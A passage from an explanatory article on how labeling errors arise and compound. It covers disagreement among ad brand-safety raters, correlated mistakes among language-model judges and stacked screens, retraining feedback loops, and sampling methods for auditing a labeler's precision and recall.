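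2. A publisher can also add the provider's code to its own pages. When a reader opens an article, the code requests the label and attaches it to a message to Google Ad Manager, the system that chooses which ad to show. The label passes through the reader's browser, where researchers can record it.

In both cases the publisher may lose money without learning which label was responsible. A missing label can have the same effect. According to Rijo, Google's ad-buying software has an option to block pages that IAS has not rated, which treats them as unsafe. Rijo also notes that the standard format for auction messages has no field for a safety score, so the bidding software receives the label in the provider's own format.

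Providers once had a common reference for their categories. In 2020 an industry group, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, published a list of 11 kinds of content unfit for any advertiser, with three levels of risk for less extreme material. The group closed in August 2024 after X sued it. The market for these ratings is still expanding, and Rijo reports in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (2026) that IAS is testing its service on ads in ChatGPT.

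### Three providers, one article

Smith and colleagues collected data from 4,352 articles on 51 news domains through the browser route. They found ratings for 3,219 of them, of which 1,416 (43.99%) had an unsafe rating from at least one provider. The share was 52.14% on general news sites and 32.67% on sites about a particular subject, such as business.

The 43.99% depends partly on how the researchers defined "unsafe". IAS usually rates an article separately in 29 categories, without an overall verdict. The researchers called an article unsafe if IAS flagged it in any category, even at low risk. An advertiser that cared only about alcohol and terrorism would block far fewer articles. The 43.99% is therefore the share of articles that could lose ads from the most cautious advertisers. The study did not measure how many articles actually lost ads.

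More than one provider had rated 672 of the articles. Exactly two had rated 583 of these, and they disagreed about the overall label on 22.98%. All three had rated the other 89, all from Forbes, and at least one differed from the others on 41.57%. The second percentage is higher partly because three raters have more chances to disagree. With yes-or-no labels, the three-way figure is always 1.5 times the average disagreement between pairs, so 41.57% corresponds to an average of 27.7% per pair, only moderately higher than 22.98%.

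Raw percentages can also make agreement look better than it is. Two labelers that each flagged 1% of posts at random would agree on 98% of them, because both would pass nearly everything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. IAS and DoubleVerify disagreed on 37.23% of the 94 articles that both rated, and their alpha was 0.19, which implies that they would have disagreed on about 46% by chance. Alpha was 0.42 for Oracle and IAS, 0.53 for Oracle and DoubleVerify, and 0.35 for all three. The usual recommendation is an alpha of at least 0.8, or at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

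Different thresholds could explain some of the disagreement, but moving a threshold would not make IAS and Oracle agree. IAS rated 53.72% of its articles as unsafe, compared with 22.22% for Oracle, although the two sets of articles were different. If IAS were just a stricter version of Oracle, it would flag every article that Oracle flagged, but it rated 21 of those articles as safe.

The providers also disagree about individual subjects, so the number of categories doesn't explain everything. The table gives some of the researchers' comparisons. It counts only articles that at least one of the two providers flagged for the subject, because the providers agree by default about the many unrelated articles.

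| Subject | Providers | Disagreements | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Oracle, IAS | 27 of 31 (87%) | 0.19 |
| Drugs | Oracle, IAS | 8 of 9 (89%) | 0.19 |
| Violence | IAS, DoubleVerify | 19 of 26 (73%) | 0.31 |
| Terrorism | Oracle, IAS | 12 of 18 (67%) | 0.48 |
| Crime | Oracle, IAS | 37 of 61 (61%) | 0.50 |
| Death or injury | Oracle, DoubleVerify | 24 of 42 (57%) | 0.56 |
| Terrorism | Oracle, DoubleVerify | 5 of 12 (42%) | 0.73 |

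Oracle and IAS agreed that four articles contained hate speech and disagreed about 27. Across all the comparisons, the providers disagreed in 231 of 369 cases (62.60%). Some rows include very few articles, so the order of the subjects is uncertain. The researchers also ignored levels of risk, so they counted it as agreement when one provider called an article low risk and another called it high risk.

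IAS's finer categories sometimes conflict. Of the 179 articles it flagged as "adult" or "sexual content", it rated 155 as safe in the other category. Different definitions may explain some of these conflicts, but not all of them. IAS rated twelve articles about sexual assault, sex trafficking or rape as safe in one of the two categories, and it gave an article about building a highway in Arizona a medium risk of adult content. An advertiser that blocks only one of the categories may not get the protection it expects.

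### What disagreement can prove

If two providers answer the same yes-or-no question about an article differently, one of them must be wrong. Disagreement on 22.98% of articles would then mean that at least 11.5% of the two providers' labels were wrong, but it would not show how many of the errors each provider made. The error rate could also be much higher, because both providers may be wrong when they agree.

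Even that minimum is doubtful for the overall labels, because the providers use different categories to decide what is unsafe. IAS has a category for infectious diseases and Oracle doesn't, so an article about an outbreak could be unsafe under IAS's definition and safe under Oracle's even if both applied their own rules correctly. The disagreements about single subjects are stronger evidence of error, although each company may still define "crime" or "hate speech" differently.

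Smith and colleagues had no reference labels, so they could not rank the providers by accuracy. They read some of the articles and found apparent mistakes by all three. IAS rated an article about an update for Samsung phones as high risk for drug content. Oracle labeled a *New Yorker* article about Black identity as crime. DoubleVerify did not flag death or injury in a report on exploding pagers that mentioned 9 deaths and 2,750 injuries. These examples show that each provider makes errors, but not how often.

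An older comparison had the same limitation. Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers*, last updated in 2021, found that two providers, Comscore and Oracle's Moat, agreed on only 58.7% of 25,730 *Wall Street Journal* articles. It also found that an *Economist* article on molecular biology had a death and injury label, probably because biologists use the term "programmed cell death". IAS objected to a different part of the analysis, saying that Adalytics had mistaken other data for advertisers' lists of blocked keywords.

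A study can avoid the problem by treating one provider as correct, but its results then depend on that provider. AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories* reports a test by IAS and Reuters in which a typical list of blocked keywords would have blocked 54% of the news pages that IAS's language-analysis software had cleared. Such a list can block an article about a film because the article's web address contains the word "shot". Keyword lists clearly make such errors, but the test's standard was software that IAS itself sells, and the results of Smith and colleagues give reason to doubt that standard.

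The Reuters test also shows why the number of wrong labels may not reflect their effect on ad views. In the lifestyle section, the keywords would have blocked 4.27% of the cleared pages, but those pages accounted for 13.5% of the section's ad views. The test involved no live advertising. According to IAS, keywords alone block 0.25% of the ad views it handles, while Reuters says most advertisers appear to use long keyword lists.

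An advertiser can avoid conflicting labels by using a single provider, but a publisher can't, because each advertiser chooses its own provider. One advertiser may accept an article that another blocks, and rewriting the article to satisfy one provider may not satisfy the next.

### Ratings of newsworthiness

Labels for newsworthiness raise the same questions, but here the errors harm the reporter. The tool that Hagar and colleagues built is much better at finding possible stories than at rating them. Three of the researchers had identified 75 uses of AI in 20 articles. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 72 of them and listed 7 others that the researchers had not identified. Its precision was 0.91, its recall 0.96 and its F1 0.94, on a scale of 0 to 1.

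In the field test, the tool and the reporter gave the same rating to only 26.7% of the leads and came within one point on 46.7%, although their average ratings on the tool's five-point scale were close, at 3.27 for the tool and 3.47 for the reporter. Averages can be close even when individual ratings differ, because leads that the tool rates too high offset those it rates too low. The close averages are therefore consistent with the precision and recall of 0.50 at a cut-off of 4.

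The agreement percentages are rough. They correspond to 4 and 7 matches out of 15 leads, and 4 out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 52%. The reporter sampled 20 of the 274 leads, so some of those 20 apparently lacked a pair of ratings.

A cut-off of 4 may also be too high for this use. If missing a good story is ten times as bad as reading a dull lead, the reporter should open every lead with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being good. This is the reverse of the removal example. If the reporter has time for only ten leads a day, a fixed cut-off makes little sense. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions with a fixed quota, like this one, from decisions that can be made independently. The reporter needs a good ranking and should read from the top until the time runs out. A five-point scale produces many ties, so a finer score would help if the extra detail reflects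 real differences between leads.

A better cut-off would not correct errors in the ranking. The leads that the tool rated higher than the reporter did usually had vague descriptions, such as "AI-driven investigative tools". When it rated a lead lower, it tended to give too little weight to practical effects compared with technical novelty. Either error could put a vague lead above a solid one.

The human ratings were also inconsistent. When the three researchers rated the same items, Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.034 to 0.290 across pairs. The pair with the lowest kappa agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. The tool's precision of 0.50 therefore measures agreement with one reporter, and it might have been quite different with another.

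Narrower questions might be easier to agree on. The reporter often needed details that the tool's summaries lacked, including named sources, concrete examples, and when and where a newsroom had used the technology. A label could record whether the article includes each of these, leaving the reporter to decide whether the story is worth pursuing.

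## Calculating how label errors grow across stages

A platform with too many false alarms might add a second screen to check the posts that the first one flags. On the imaginary platform, the first screen flags 58,500 posts, of which 9,000 are harmful. Suppose a second screen with the same error rates checks only the 58,500 flagged posts, and the platform acts only on posts that both screens flag. The benefit depends mainly on how often the two screens make the same mistakes.

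If the two screens' errors are independent, a harmless post flagged by the first screen is no more likely than any other harmless post to be flagged by the second. Of the posts the first screen flagged, the second flags 90% of the 9,000 harmful ones, which leaves 8,100, and 5% of the 49,500 harmless ones, which leaves 2,475. Precision rises from 15.4% to 76.6%, but recall falls from 90% to 81%.

If the second screen instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 24,750 harmless posts remain flagged and precision is 24.7%. If it repeats every decision, the results are the same as with one screen.

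The second screen can have the same recall and false alarm rate over all million posts in all three cases, so a buyer can't tell the cases apart by testing each screen separately. Telling them apart requires running both screens on the same posts and counting the false alarms they share.

Shared false alarms do less damage if the platform acts when either screen flags a post. If the screens' errors were independent, this rule would catch 9,900 harmful posts and 96,525 harmless ones. If half of each screen's false alarms coincided with the other's, the number of harmless posts caught would fall to 74,250, because a post that both screens wrongly flag counts only once.

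### Why more screens can stop helping

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes repeated checks of a language model's answers. In Han's model, each wrong answer has its own chance of getting past a check. The wrong answers that survive one check tend to be those with a higher chance of passing, so the next check catches a smaller share of them.

One calculation starts with half of the answers right and assumes that no check ever rejects a right answer. Each check misses 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between two checks' verdicts on a wrong answer is 0.3. A formula that assumes the checks are independent predicts that about 0.2% of the answers remaining after five checks are wrong. With the correlation included, the figure is 4.7%, about twenty times as high.

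To reproduce the effect on the imaginary platform, suppose that 4,950 harmless posts quote a threat that the author received, and that every available screen flags them. These posts make up a tenth of the first screen's false alarms. The screens' errors on all other posts are independent, and the platform acts only on posts that every screen flags.

| Number of screens | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged, all errors independent | Precision | Harmless posts flagged, 4,950 always flagged | Precision |
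|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| 2 | 8,100 | 2,475 | 76.6% | 6,965 | 53.8% |
| 3 | 7,290 | 124 | 98.3% | 5,041 | 59.1% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 6 | 99.9% | 4,954 | 57.0% |

With the shared blind spot, the fourth screen lowers precision. Almost all the remaining false alarms are posts that no screen will clear, but each new screen still drops a tenth of the harmful posts. Han shows more generally that another check helps only if, among the items that passed all the earlier checks, it accepts right ones more often than wrong ones. A check with good average error rates can still fail this condition.

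### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

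Kohli converts the correlation between the models' errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

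Some of those errors may be defensible answers, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people chose the same answer. If the false alarms of the imaginary platform's two screens had a correlation of 0.391, about 20,900 of the 49,500 would survive the second screen. That is closer to half than to the number that would survive if the two screens' false alarms were independent.

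*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten models choosing the better of two answers were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Treating every vote as independent also made weak results look strong. In repeated samples of 100 pairs, a test that counted every vote separately found a statistically significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

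Models can share errors because they learned from many of the same web pages, because they share a base model, or because one learned from another's labels, as in the Turkish filtering project. Even unrelated models can make the same error when a post is hard to judge from its text alone. For example, "I'll kill you" may be a threat or a joke between friends playing a game, and both models could guess wrong.

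Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured some of these influences in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% from random choice. On this second leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with a rate of agreement about 7 percentage points higher, and a shared architecture with one about 8 points higher. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for these factors.

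Buying the second screen from another company may therefore achieve little. Han recommends using a different model family, among other changes, but in Kohli, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different families. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

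Han also suggests using a different source of evidence, which seems more promising for moderation. A second screen that receives the original post along with the reply could recognize the joke between friends, while one that receives only the reply might not. The platform would still have to measure how much the screens' errors overlap, because the extra context may not help with every kind of post.

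### Many small chances of a false alarm

Errors also accumulate when a system combines labels from many posts. The imaginary platform pauses an author's account after three flags in a week. If an author writes 100 harmless posts that week, and each has an independent 5% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of no flags is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The author therefore has about a 99.4% chance of getting at least one flag.

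The chance of exactly one flag is 3.1%, and of exactly two, 8.1%. Subtracting these and the chance of no flags from 100% leaves an 88% chance of three or more flags, which trigger a pause. An author with 10 harmless posts would have a 1.2% chance of being paused. The rule therefore penalizes people largely for posting often, although nobody may have intended that.

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would lower the frequent author's chance of being paused from 88% to 1.4%. The platform could also keep the 5% rate and require ten flags in a week. That would lower the chance to 2.8%, but it would let authors publish more harmful posts before being paused.

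These figures change greatly if the errors are not independent. In an extreme case, the labeler flags every post by 5% of harmless authors, perhaps because of their dialect, and none by the rest. The false alarm rate on posts is still 5% if everyone posts equally often. Each week, 5% of the frequent authors then get a pause instead of 88%, but they are the same people every week. Counting false alarms by author, rather than by post, would distinguish the two situations.

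Using several companies' services may not protect people from one service's errors. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial models for text, images and speech, covering 1.7 million items. In every setting, the models tended to succeed or fail on the same items more often than their individual error rates would predict. A person whose speech one service misunderstands is therefore more likely than others to have trouble with the next.

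Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of job applicants in its own ranking. If the rankings were random and independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between rankings may be legitimate, since an applicant who lacks the required skills should rank low everywhere. The 20% figure therefore measures the effect of similar judgments, but not how many exclusions were mistakes.

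### Errors that training can average out

A model trained on labels may overcome some of their errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from item to item, from systematic errors, which follow a consistent pattern, as when a labeler always misreads one topic.

Suppose the platform trains a new labeler on all million posts, using the first screen's labels. If the errors are random, the screen will have flagged about 5% of harmless posts on every subject and about 90% of harmful posts of every kind. A new labeler that learned the more common label for each kind of post would pass the harmless kinds and flag the harmful ones. With enough examples, and enough information in the text to tell the kinds apart, it could become more accurate than the first screen, even though about 85%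 of the flags in its training data are wrong.

Now suppose that all 49,500 false alarms fall on posts that quote threats in order to report them. The false alarm rate is the same, but nearly every such post has a flag. The new labeler will learn to flag these posts too, and training it on another million posts with the same error would only make it more likely to flag them.

Language models' labeling errors often resemble the second case. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes a language model that searched passages for particular kinds of justification. It flagged too many, so a person checked 60 of the flagged passages in each category. The false positives followed recurring patterns. In one, the passage discussed whether a criterion was relevant, but the model labeled it as using that criterion.

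*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared a language model's errors with the kind of artificial errors researchers add to test training methods. The overall error rates were similar, but the language model's accuracy varied more across categories, and its mistakes reflected relationships between categories. A training method that works well with artificial errors may therefore do worse with a language model's labels.

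Adding data may not solve the problem either. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) compared small classifiers trained on language models' labels with ones trained on reference labels. In the worst case, on an e-commerce dataset with several categories, accuracy was 66.05% with labels from a small language model and 96.26% with reference labels. Classifiers trained on the automated labels also stopped improving earlier as the data grew. The paper attributes this plateau to systematic errors.

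### When a labeler helps choose its next training data

The labeler's mistakes can also affect which labels people correct. Suppose moderators review all 58,500 flagged posts, and the platform uses their decisions to train a new version of the labeler. The moderators confirm 9,000 flags and correct 49,500. Nobody reviews the 1,000 harmful posts that the labeler missed, so they enter the next training set labeled harmless.

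The new version will probably produce fewer false alarms, and the moderators will see its precision improve. But suppose the missed posts share a new slang term, and more users adopt it because posts containing it stay up. If the number of missed posts doubles with each version while the labeler keeps catching the other 9,000 harmful posts, recall falls from 90% to 82% and then to 69%. The moderators would not see this decline, because their figures include only flagged posts.

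Reusing training data for later versions can make an early error last even longer. A harmful post that the first version missed is still labeled harmless when the third version is trained, even if the third would otherwise have recognized it as harmful. To break the cycle, someone has to review posts that the labeler marked harmless and correct the old labels as well as the new ones.

Systems that revise themselves without this kind of outside information can also run out of useful corrections. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) tracked 49 runs in which a detector of fake medical images repeatedly proposed changes to itself. Performance typically improved for 4 to 10 rounds and then declined, as new proposals began to repeat old ones or add noise. One run proposed the same entry, about a missing part of the brain, in eight consecutive versions. *MedForge-RSI* found that drawing proposals from more varied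 sources and removing outdated entries helped.

### How much of the final error comes from earlier stages

Errors from a pipeline's first stage can spread without causing most of the errors in later stages. In *CoCoReviewBench*, faulty input raised a later step's error rate from 31.41% to 47.45%, but most of that step's errors occurred on items with correct input.

The reason is that faulty input was uncommon. Weighted by the number of words, 89% of the material had correct input. The overall error rate was therefore:

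0.89 × 31.41% + 0.11 × 47.45% = about 33.2%

Even if perfect input had reduced the error rate on the remaining 11% to 31.41%, the overall rate would have fallen by only 1.8 percentage points, so an engineer would gain more by improving the later step.

The 1.8 points may also be too high an estimate, because difficult papers can cause errors at both steps. The later step judged everything correctly for 48% of the 50 papers that people checked, and everything incorrectly for 18%. Only 12% of papers had 40% to 60% of judgments correct. A fairer test would run the later step twice on the same papers, once with the faulty input and once with a corrected version. The difference between the two runs would measure the effect of the input separately from the difficulty of the paper.

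A small number of early errors can matter if later stages rarely remove them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of false claims at the first stage of a financial-analysis pipeline but only 50.9% at the fourth. By then, other models had built calculations and explanations on the false figures, so the text looked consistent. The last model in the pipeline had no source documents to check the text against.

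A model can notice an error and still fail to correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested models that revised their own answers or debated with other models. When a model noticed that an earlier answer was wrong, its replacement was also wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the test. This mainly affects tasks with many possible answers. If the only labels are "harmful" and "harmless", replacing a wrong label always gives the right one, but if a pipeline sorts posts into 30 kinds of harm, a model that rejects one label still has to choose among the other 29.

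### Passing on alternatives instead of one answer

Errors from an early stage do less damage if the stage also passes on how uncertain its answers are. In 2006, Jenny Finkel, Christopher Manning and Andrew Ng proposed a way to do this for programs that analyze language in several steps, such as identifying names before working out who did what to whom. These programs usually passed only the most likely answer from each step to the next. The proposed method instead drew many possible answers from each step, choosing likelier ones more often, and ran the next step on each. It then selected the most common final answer.

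A numerical example by Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, shows why this can change the result. Suppose a classifier first chooses between two broad categories, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Within the first category, the likeliest specific label has a probability of 0.51. Within the second, it has a probability of 0.90. A system that commits to the likelier category will choose the first label, but multiplying the probabilities favors the other:

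first label: 0.55 × 0.51 = 0.28

second label: 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.41

In 1,000 random draws, the 2006 method would reach the first label about 280 times and the second about 405 times. Joy's method calculates the same probabilities directly by running the classifier for every category. Hard routing, which commits to one category, runs the classifier fewer times but can't correct a wrong category.

Joy tested both approaches on 2,500 questions and requests from three datasets, using two classifiers, Laya and a commercial one called Jev. For comparison, each classifier also chose directly from the full list of specific labels. The last two columns of the table show how many answers became right or wrong when the classifier weighed all categories instead of choosing directly.

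| Classifier and dataset | Direct choice | Commit to one category | Weigh all categories | Answers gained | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, TREC | 72.2% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 28 | 87 |
| Jev, CLINC150 | 91.0% | 64.6% | 68.1% | 21 | 250 |
| Jev, MASSIVE | 83.3% | 65.9% | 66.9% | 18 | 182 |
| Laya, TREC | 28.8% | 33.4% | 34.4% | 80 | 52 |
| Laya, CLINC150 | 23.1% | 33.9% | 44.4% | 337 | 124 |
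| Laya, MASSIVE | 23.8% | 32.9% | 33.0% | 198 | 106 |

In all six cases, weighing all categories was more accurate than committing to one, though sometimes by very little. The largest improvement was Laya's on CLINC150, a set of customer requests, where weighing all categories corrected 106 answers and made one correct answer wrong.

But Jev did much better without the broad categories. Weighing all categories instead of choosing a label directly gained Jev 67 right answers and lost it 519, while Laya gained 615 and lost 282. Laya may have had trouble with long lists of labels, since changing their order changed its direct answer in about 62% to 77% of comparisons, but Joy did not isolate the cause. Jev was still more accurate than Laya under every method.

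Jev's losses came largely from choosing the wrong category. When it committed to one category on CLINC150, 317 of its 354 errors involved the wrong category. For example, when Jev could choose a label directly for a request to pay an electricity bill, it correctly chose "pay bill". When it had to choose a broad category first, it chose "utility", but the dataset puts bill payments under "banking". Weighing all categories could not recover the right answer, because Jev's recorded probability for "banking" was zero, and multiplying that by any later probability still gives zero.

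Alternative labels can also help in training. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025), a language model suggests several possible labels for an item, and a smaller model learns from all of them. The paper mathematically compares learning from a teacher model's best answer with learning from its best two. Under the paper's assumptions, learning from the best answer works if the right label is more common in the teacher's training data than each wrong label by a certain margin. Learning from the best two works if the right label is more common by any amount. Neither result covers a systematic error so frequent that a wrong label is more common than the right one.

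### Improvements that make the whole system worse

Improving one labeler in a pipeline should usually improve the final decisions, but it can make them worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-defeating improvement, but only if a later model performs worse even after developers retrain it on the improved model's output. The staffing team's outdated formula, described earlier, would not qualify, because recalculating its ratio would solve the problem.

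One possible cause is that the upgrade improves something the later model doesn't need. Wu and colleagues studied software that uses images from two cameras to estimate distances, so that other models can find cars and pedestrians. The software measures how far each object shifts between the two images. Distant objects shift much less than nearby ones, so a small error in the measured shift can produce a large error in the estimated distance of a faraway car.

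A new version reduced the average error in the shift from 1.28 to 1.21. It was better for objects within 20 meters but worse farther away, where most of the cars were. One car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a second detector's fell by a similar amount.

The result for pedestrians is more surprising. The test counted only those within 20 meters, where the distance estimates had improved, but one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. Wu and colleagues suspected that worse estimates for distant pedestrians were interfering with its training. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, it scored 34.20 with the new estimates and 30.53 with the old ones, though 34.20 was still no better than the original 34.42. A different detector improved overall, from 43.02 to 46.14.

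A later model can also depend on differences between two labelers' errors. For example, suppose two labelers are meant to flag only threats in a set of 1,000 posts that includes 100 threats and 100 violent jokes. Labeler A flags both the threats and the jokes, so it makes 100 errors. Labeler B flags only the jokes, so it makes 200. A final rule that acts when A flags a post and B doesn't would find exactly the 100 threats.

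Suppose B's developers then train it to recognize threats, but it still flags the jokes. It now makes 100 errors instead of 200. But its answers are now identical to A's, so no final rule that uses only those answers can separate threats from jokes, even if the rule is retrained.

This example is artificial, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their own versions may seem contrived. Later research makes the underlying problem more plausible, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. Similarly, when one of the commercial models that Stanford HAI describes improved, the gains went mostly to people whom other models already classified correctly. But neither study tested whether a later model got worse.

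*MedForge-RSI* reports a more direct example of an update that failed as a whole. In one run, the system accepted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. Together they reversed the balance between its two kinds of error, and it then recognized 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds of changes did not fix this. Testing the combined version on both real and fake images could have revealed the problem, which could not have been found by testing each change separately.

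## Auditing labels against a human-checked sample

The earlier calculations took the labeler's error rates as given. A real platform has to estimate them by having people check a sample of posts. An audit of this kind has six steps:

1. State the decision that the audit will inform, and the result that would change it.
2. Define the categories, and decide whether to count posts or views.
3. Draw random samples from flagged and unflagged posts separately, and record each post's chance of selection.
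4. Have people label the posts without seeing the labeler's answer.
5. Weight the results so that each group counts according to its real size.
6. Report each estimate with an interval, for the whole platform and for important subgroups.

Suppose the imaginary platform's training-data team will use the unflagged posts only if the labeler catches at least 80% of harmful posts. The team should set that target before anyone checks a post, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends. Otherwise, the team may be tempted to accept whatever figure the check produces.

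Counting posts suits this team because each post enters the training text once. A team concerned with what users see may prefer to count views, since one missed post can reach more people than a thousand others combined. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that makes a daily estimate of the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule.

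### How many flagged posts to check

To estimate precision, reviewers check a random sample of flagged posts. If a share p of n posts turns out to be harmful, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 400 posts checked and a precision of 15.4%, the margin of error is 3.5 percentage points. Precision is probably between 12% and 19%, so the labeler correctly flagged between about 7,000 and 11,000 posts. Halving the margin would require checking 1,600 posts, four times as many.

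Estimates for subgroups are much rougher. If 40 of the 400 posts are in Portuguese and 6 of those are harmful, the precision for Portuguese could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. An auditor who wants a margin of 5 points for every language needs about 200 flagged posts in each. With 20 subgroups, about one of the 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance, so auditors should draw a second sample before anyone acts on a single bad result.

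The formula also assumes that the posts are independent. Thirty sampled posts from one author who keeps repeating the same joke provide little more information than one. *Dear Algo* (2026), which includes an audit of a search and recommendation system, accounts for this by recalculating its results 10,000 times, each time drawing whole users at random instead of single records. The spread of the results gives the interval.

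### Finding what the labeler missed

To estimate recall, reviewers also have to check some of the 941,500 unflagged posts. Only about one in 940 of those is harmful. A random sample of 1,000 contains about one miss on average, and the chance that it contains none is:

(1 − 1,000 / 941,500)^1,000 = about 35%

Even if an auditor finds no misses in the sample, there could be about 2,800 overall. A larger number is unlikely, because at least 95% of such samples would then include at least one miss. With 9,000 correct flags, recall could therefore be as low as 76%. If the number of correct flags is also at the low end of its range, about 7,000, recall could be as low as 71%, so the training-data team still wouldn't know whether the labeler meets its 80% target.

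*SemReuse* (2026), a method for reusing language models' stored answers to database queries, works backwards from the target. If the labeler has G correct flags and needs a recall of at least t, the number of misses can't exceed:

G × (1 − t) / t

With 9,000 correct flags and a target of 80%, the labeler can miss at most 2,250 posts. A sample of about 1,250 posts with no misses would be enough to show that it meets the target. But if the labeler missed 1,000 posts, a sample of that size has only a 26% chance of containing none of them, and an auditor who finds one has to check more posts. *SemReuse* fixes the order of these extra checks in advance and calculates limits that hold at every stage. Otherwise, an auditor could keep adding posts until the result happened to look good.

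A random sample of 10,000 unflagged posts would usually answer the question. It would contain about 11 misses, and finding 11 would put recall between about 83% and 95%. But reviewing the sample at one minute per post would take 167 hours.

### Checking more posts near the threshold

An auditor can find more misses with the same effort by checking more of the posts that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 misses are in this range:

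| Score | Unflagged posts | Misses among them | Posts sampled | Posts that each sampled post represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to just under 0.80 | 41,500 | 800 | 300 | 138 |
| Below 0.50 | 900,000 | 200 | 700 | 1,286 |

A simple random sample of 1,000 posts would include only about 44 from the upper band. With 300 posts from that band, reviewers can expect to find about six misses, and the chance of finding none falls from 35% to less than 1%.

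Suppose they find six misses, all in the upper band. Dividing 6 by 1,000 and multiplying by 941,500 would give about 5,650, more than five times the true number. The auditor instead has to count each miss as the number of posts it represents, which gives 6 × 138, or about 830. This is a little low because the sample included no misses from the lower band. About one sample in seven will include one, adding 1,286 to the estimate. These differences cancel out over many samples, so the weighted estimate is unbiased. Its typical error is about 600 misses, compared with 970 for a simple random sample.

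Shifting more of the checks to the upper band would undo the gain. With 800 posts from the upper band and 200 from the lower one, the typical error would be about 970 again, because each miss found in the lower band would count as 4,500. Even if a sample of 700 posts from the lower band contained no misses, the band could contain as many as about 3,800. A new slang term that the labeler doesn't recognize could produce these low-scoring misses, and ruling them out takes a large sample from the lower band.

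The auditor should weight the counts and add them up before calculating recall. Recall is by definition 100% among flagged posts and 0% among unflagged ones, so averaging the two by group size would give a meaningless 5.85%. *Dear Algo* notes that precision needs no weights if every flagged post had the same chance of selection.

The number of labels this kind of sampling saves depends on how rare the errors are and how well the scores predict them. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divided items into groups and then favored those in each group whose scores suggested an error. On a collection where the classifier mislabeled about 0.44% of items, 500 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 3,200 random ones. On two others, where it mislabeled about 19%, the method was only 1.4 to 1.7 times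 as efficient as random sampling. On a small medical dataset, using the scores without the groups brought no gain.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues are more likely to select content for labeling if it has many views and a high risk score. For the same number of labels, this finds 6 to 11.4 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the interval around the estimate by 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval wider than ignoring the score did. Making the simulated score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but left the estimates unbiased.

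The best way to divide the checks also depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated checking 600 paragraphs to see how well a model found those about wages, a rare topic. Taking 60 from each of ten score bands cut the typical error in recall from 3.4 percentage points to 1.4. (The paper calls these figures variances, but they match the standard deviations that samples of this size should produce.) *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) used 200 checks to estimate a model's accuracy on exam questions. The typical error was 4.56 points when each confidence group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 when each group's share matched its size. Most answers belonged to a few large groups, so even a simple random sample would have done better than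 the equal split, with an error of about 2.8 points.

### Hiding the labeler's answer

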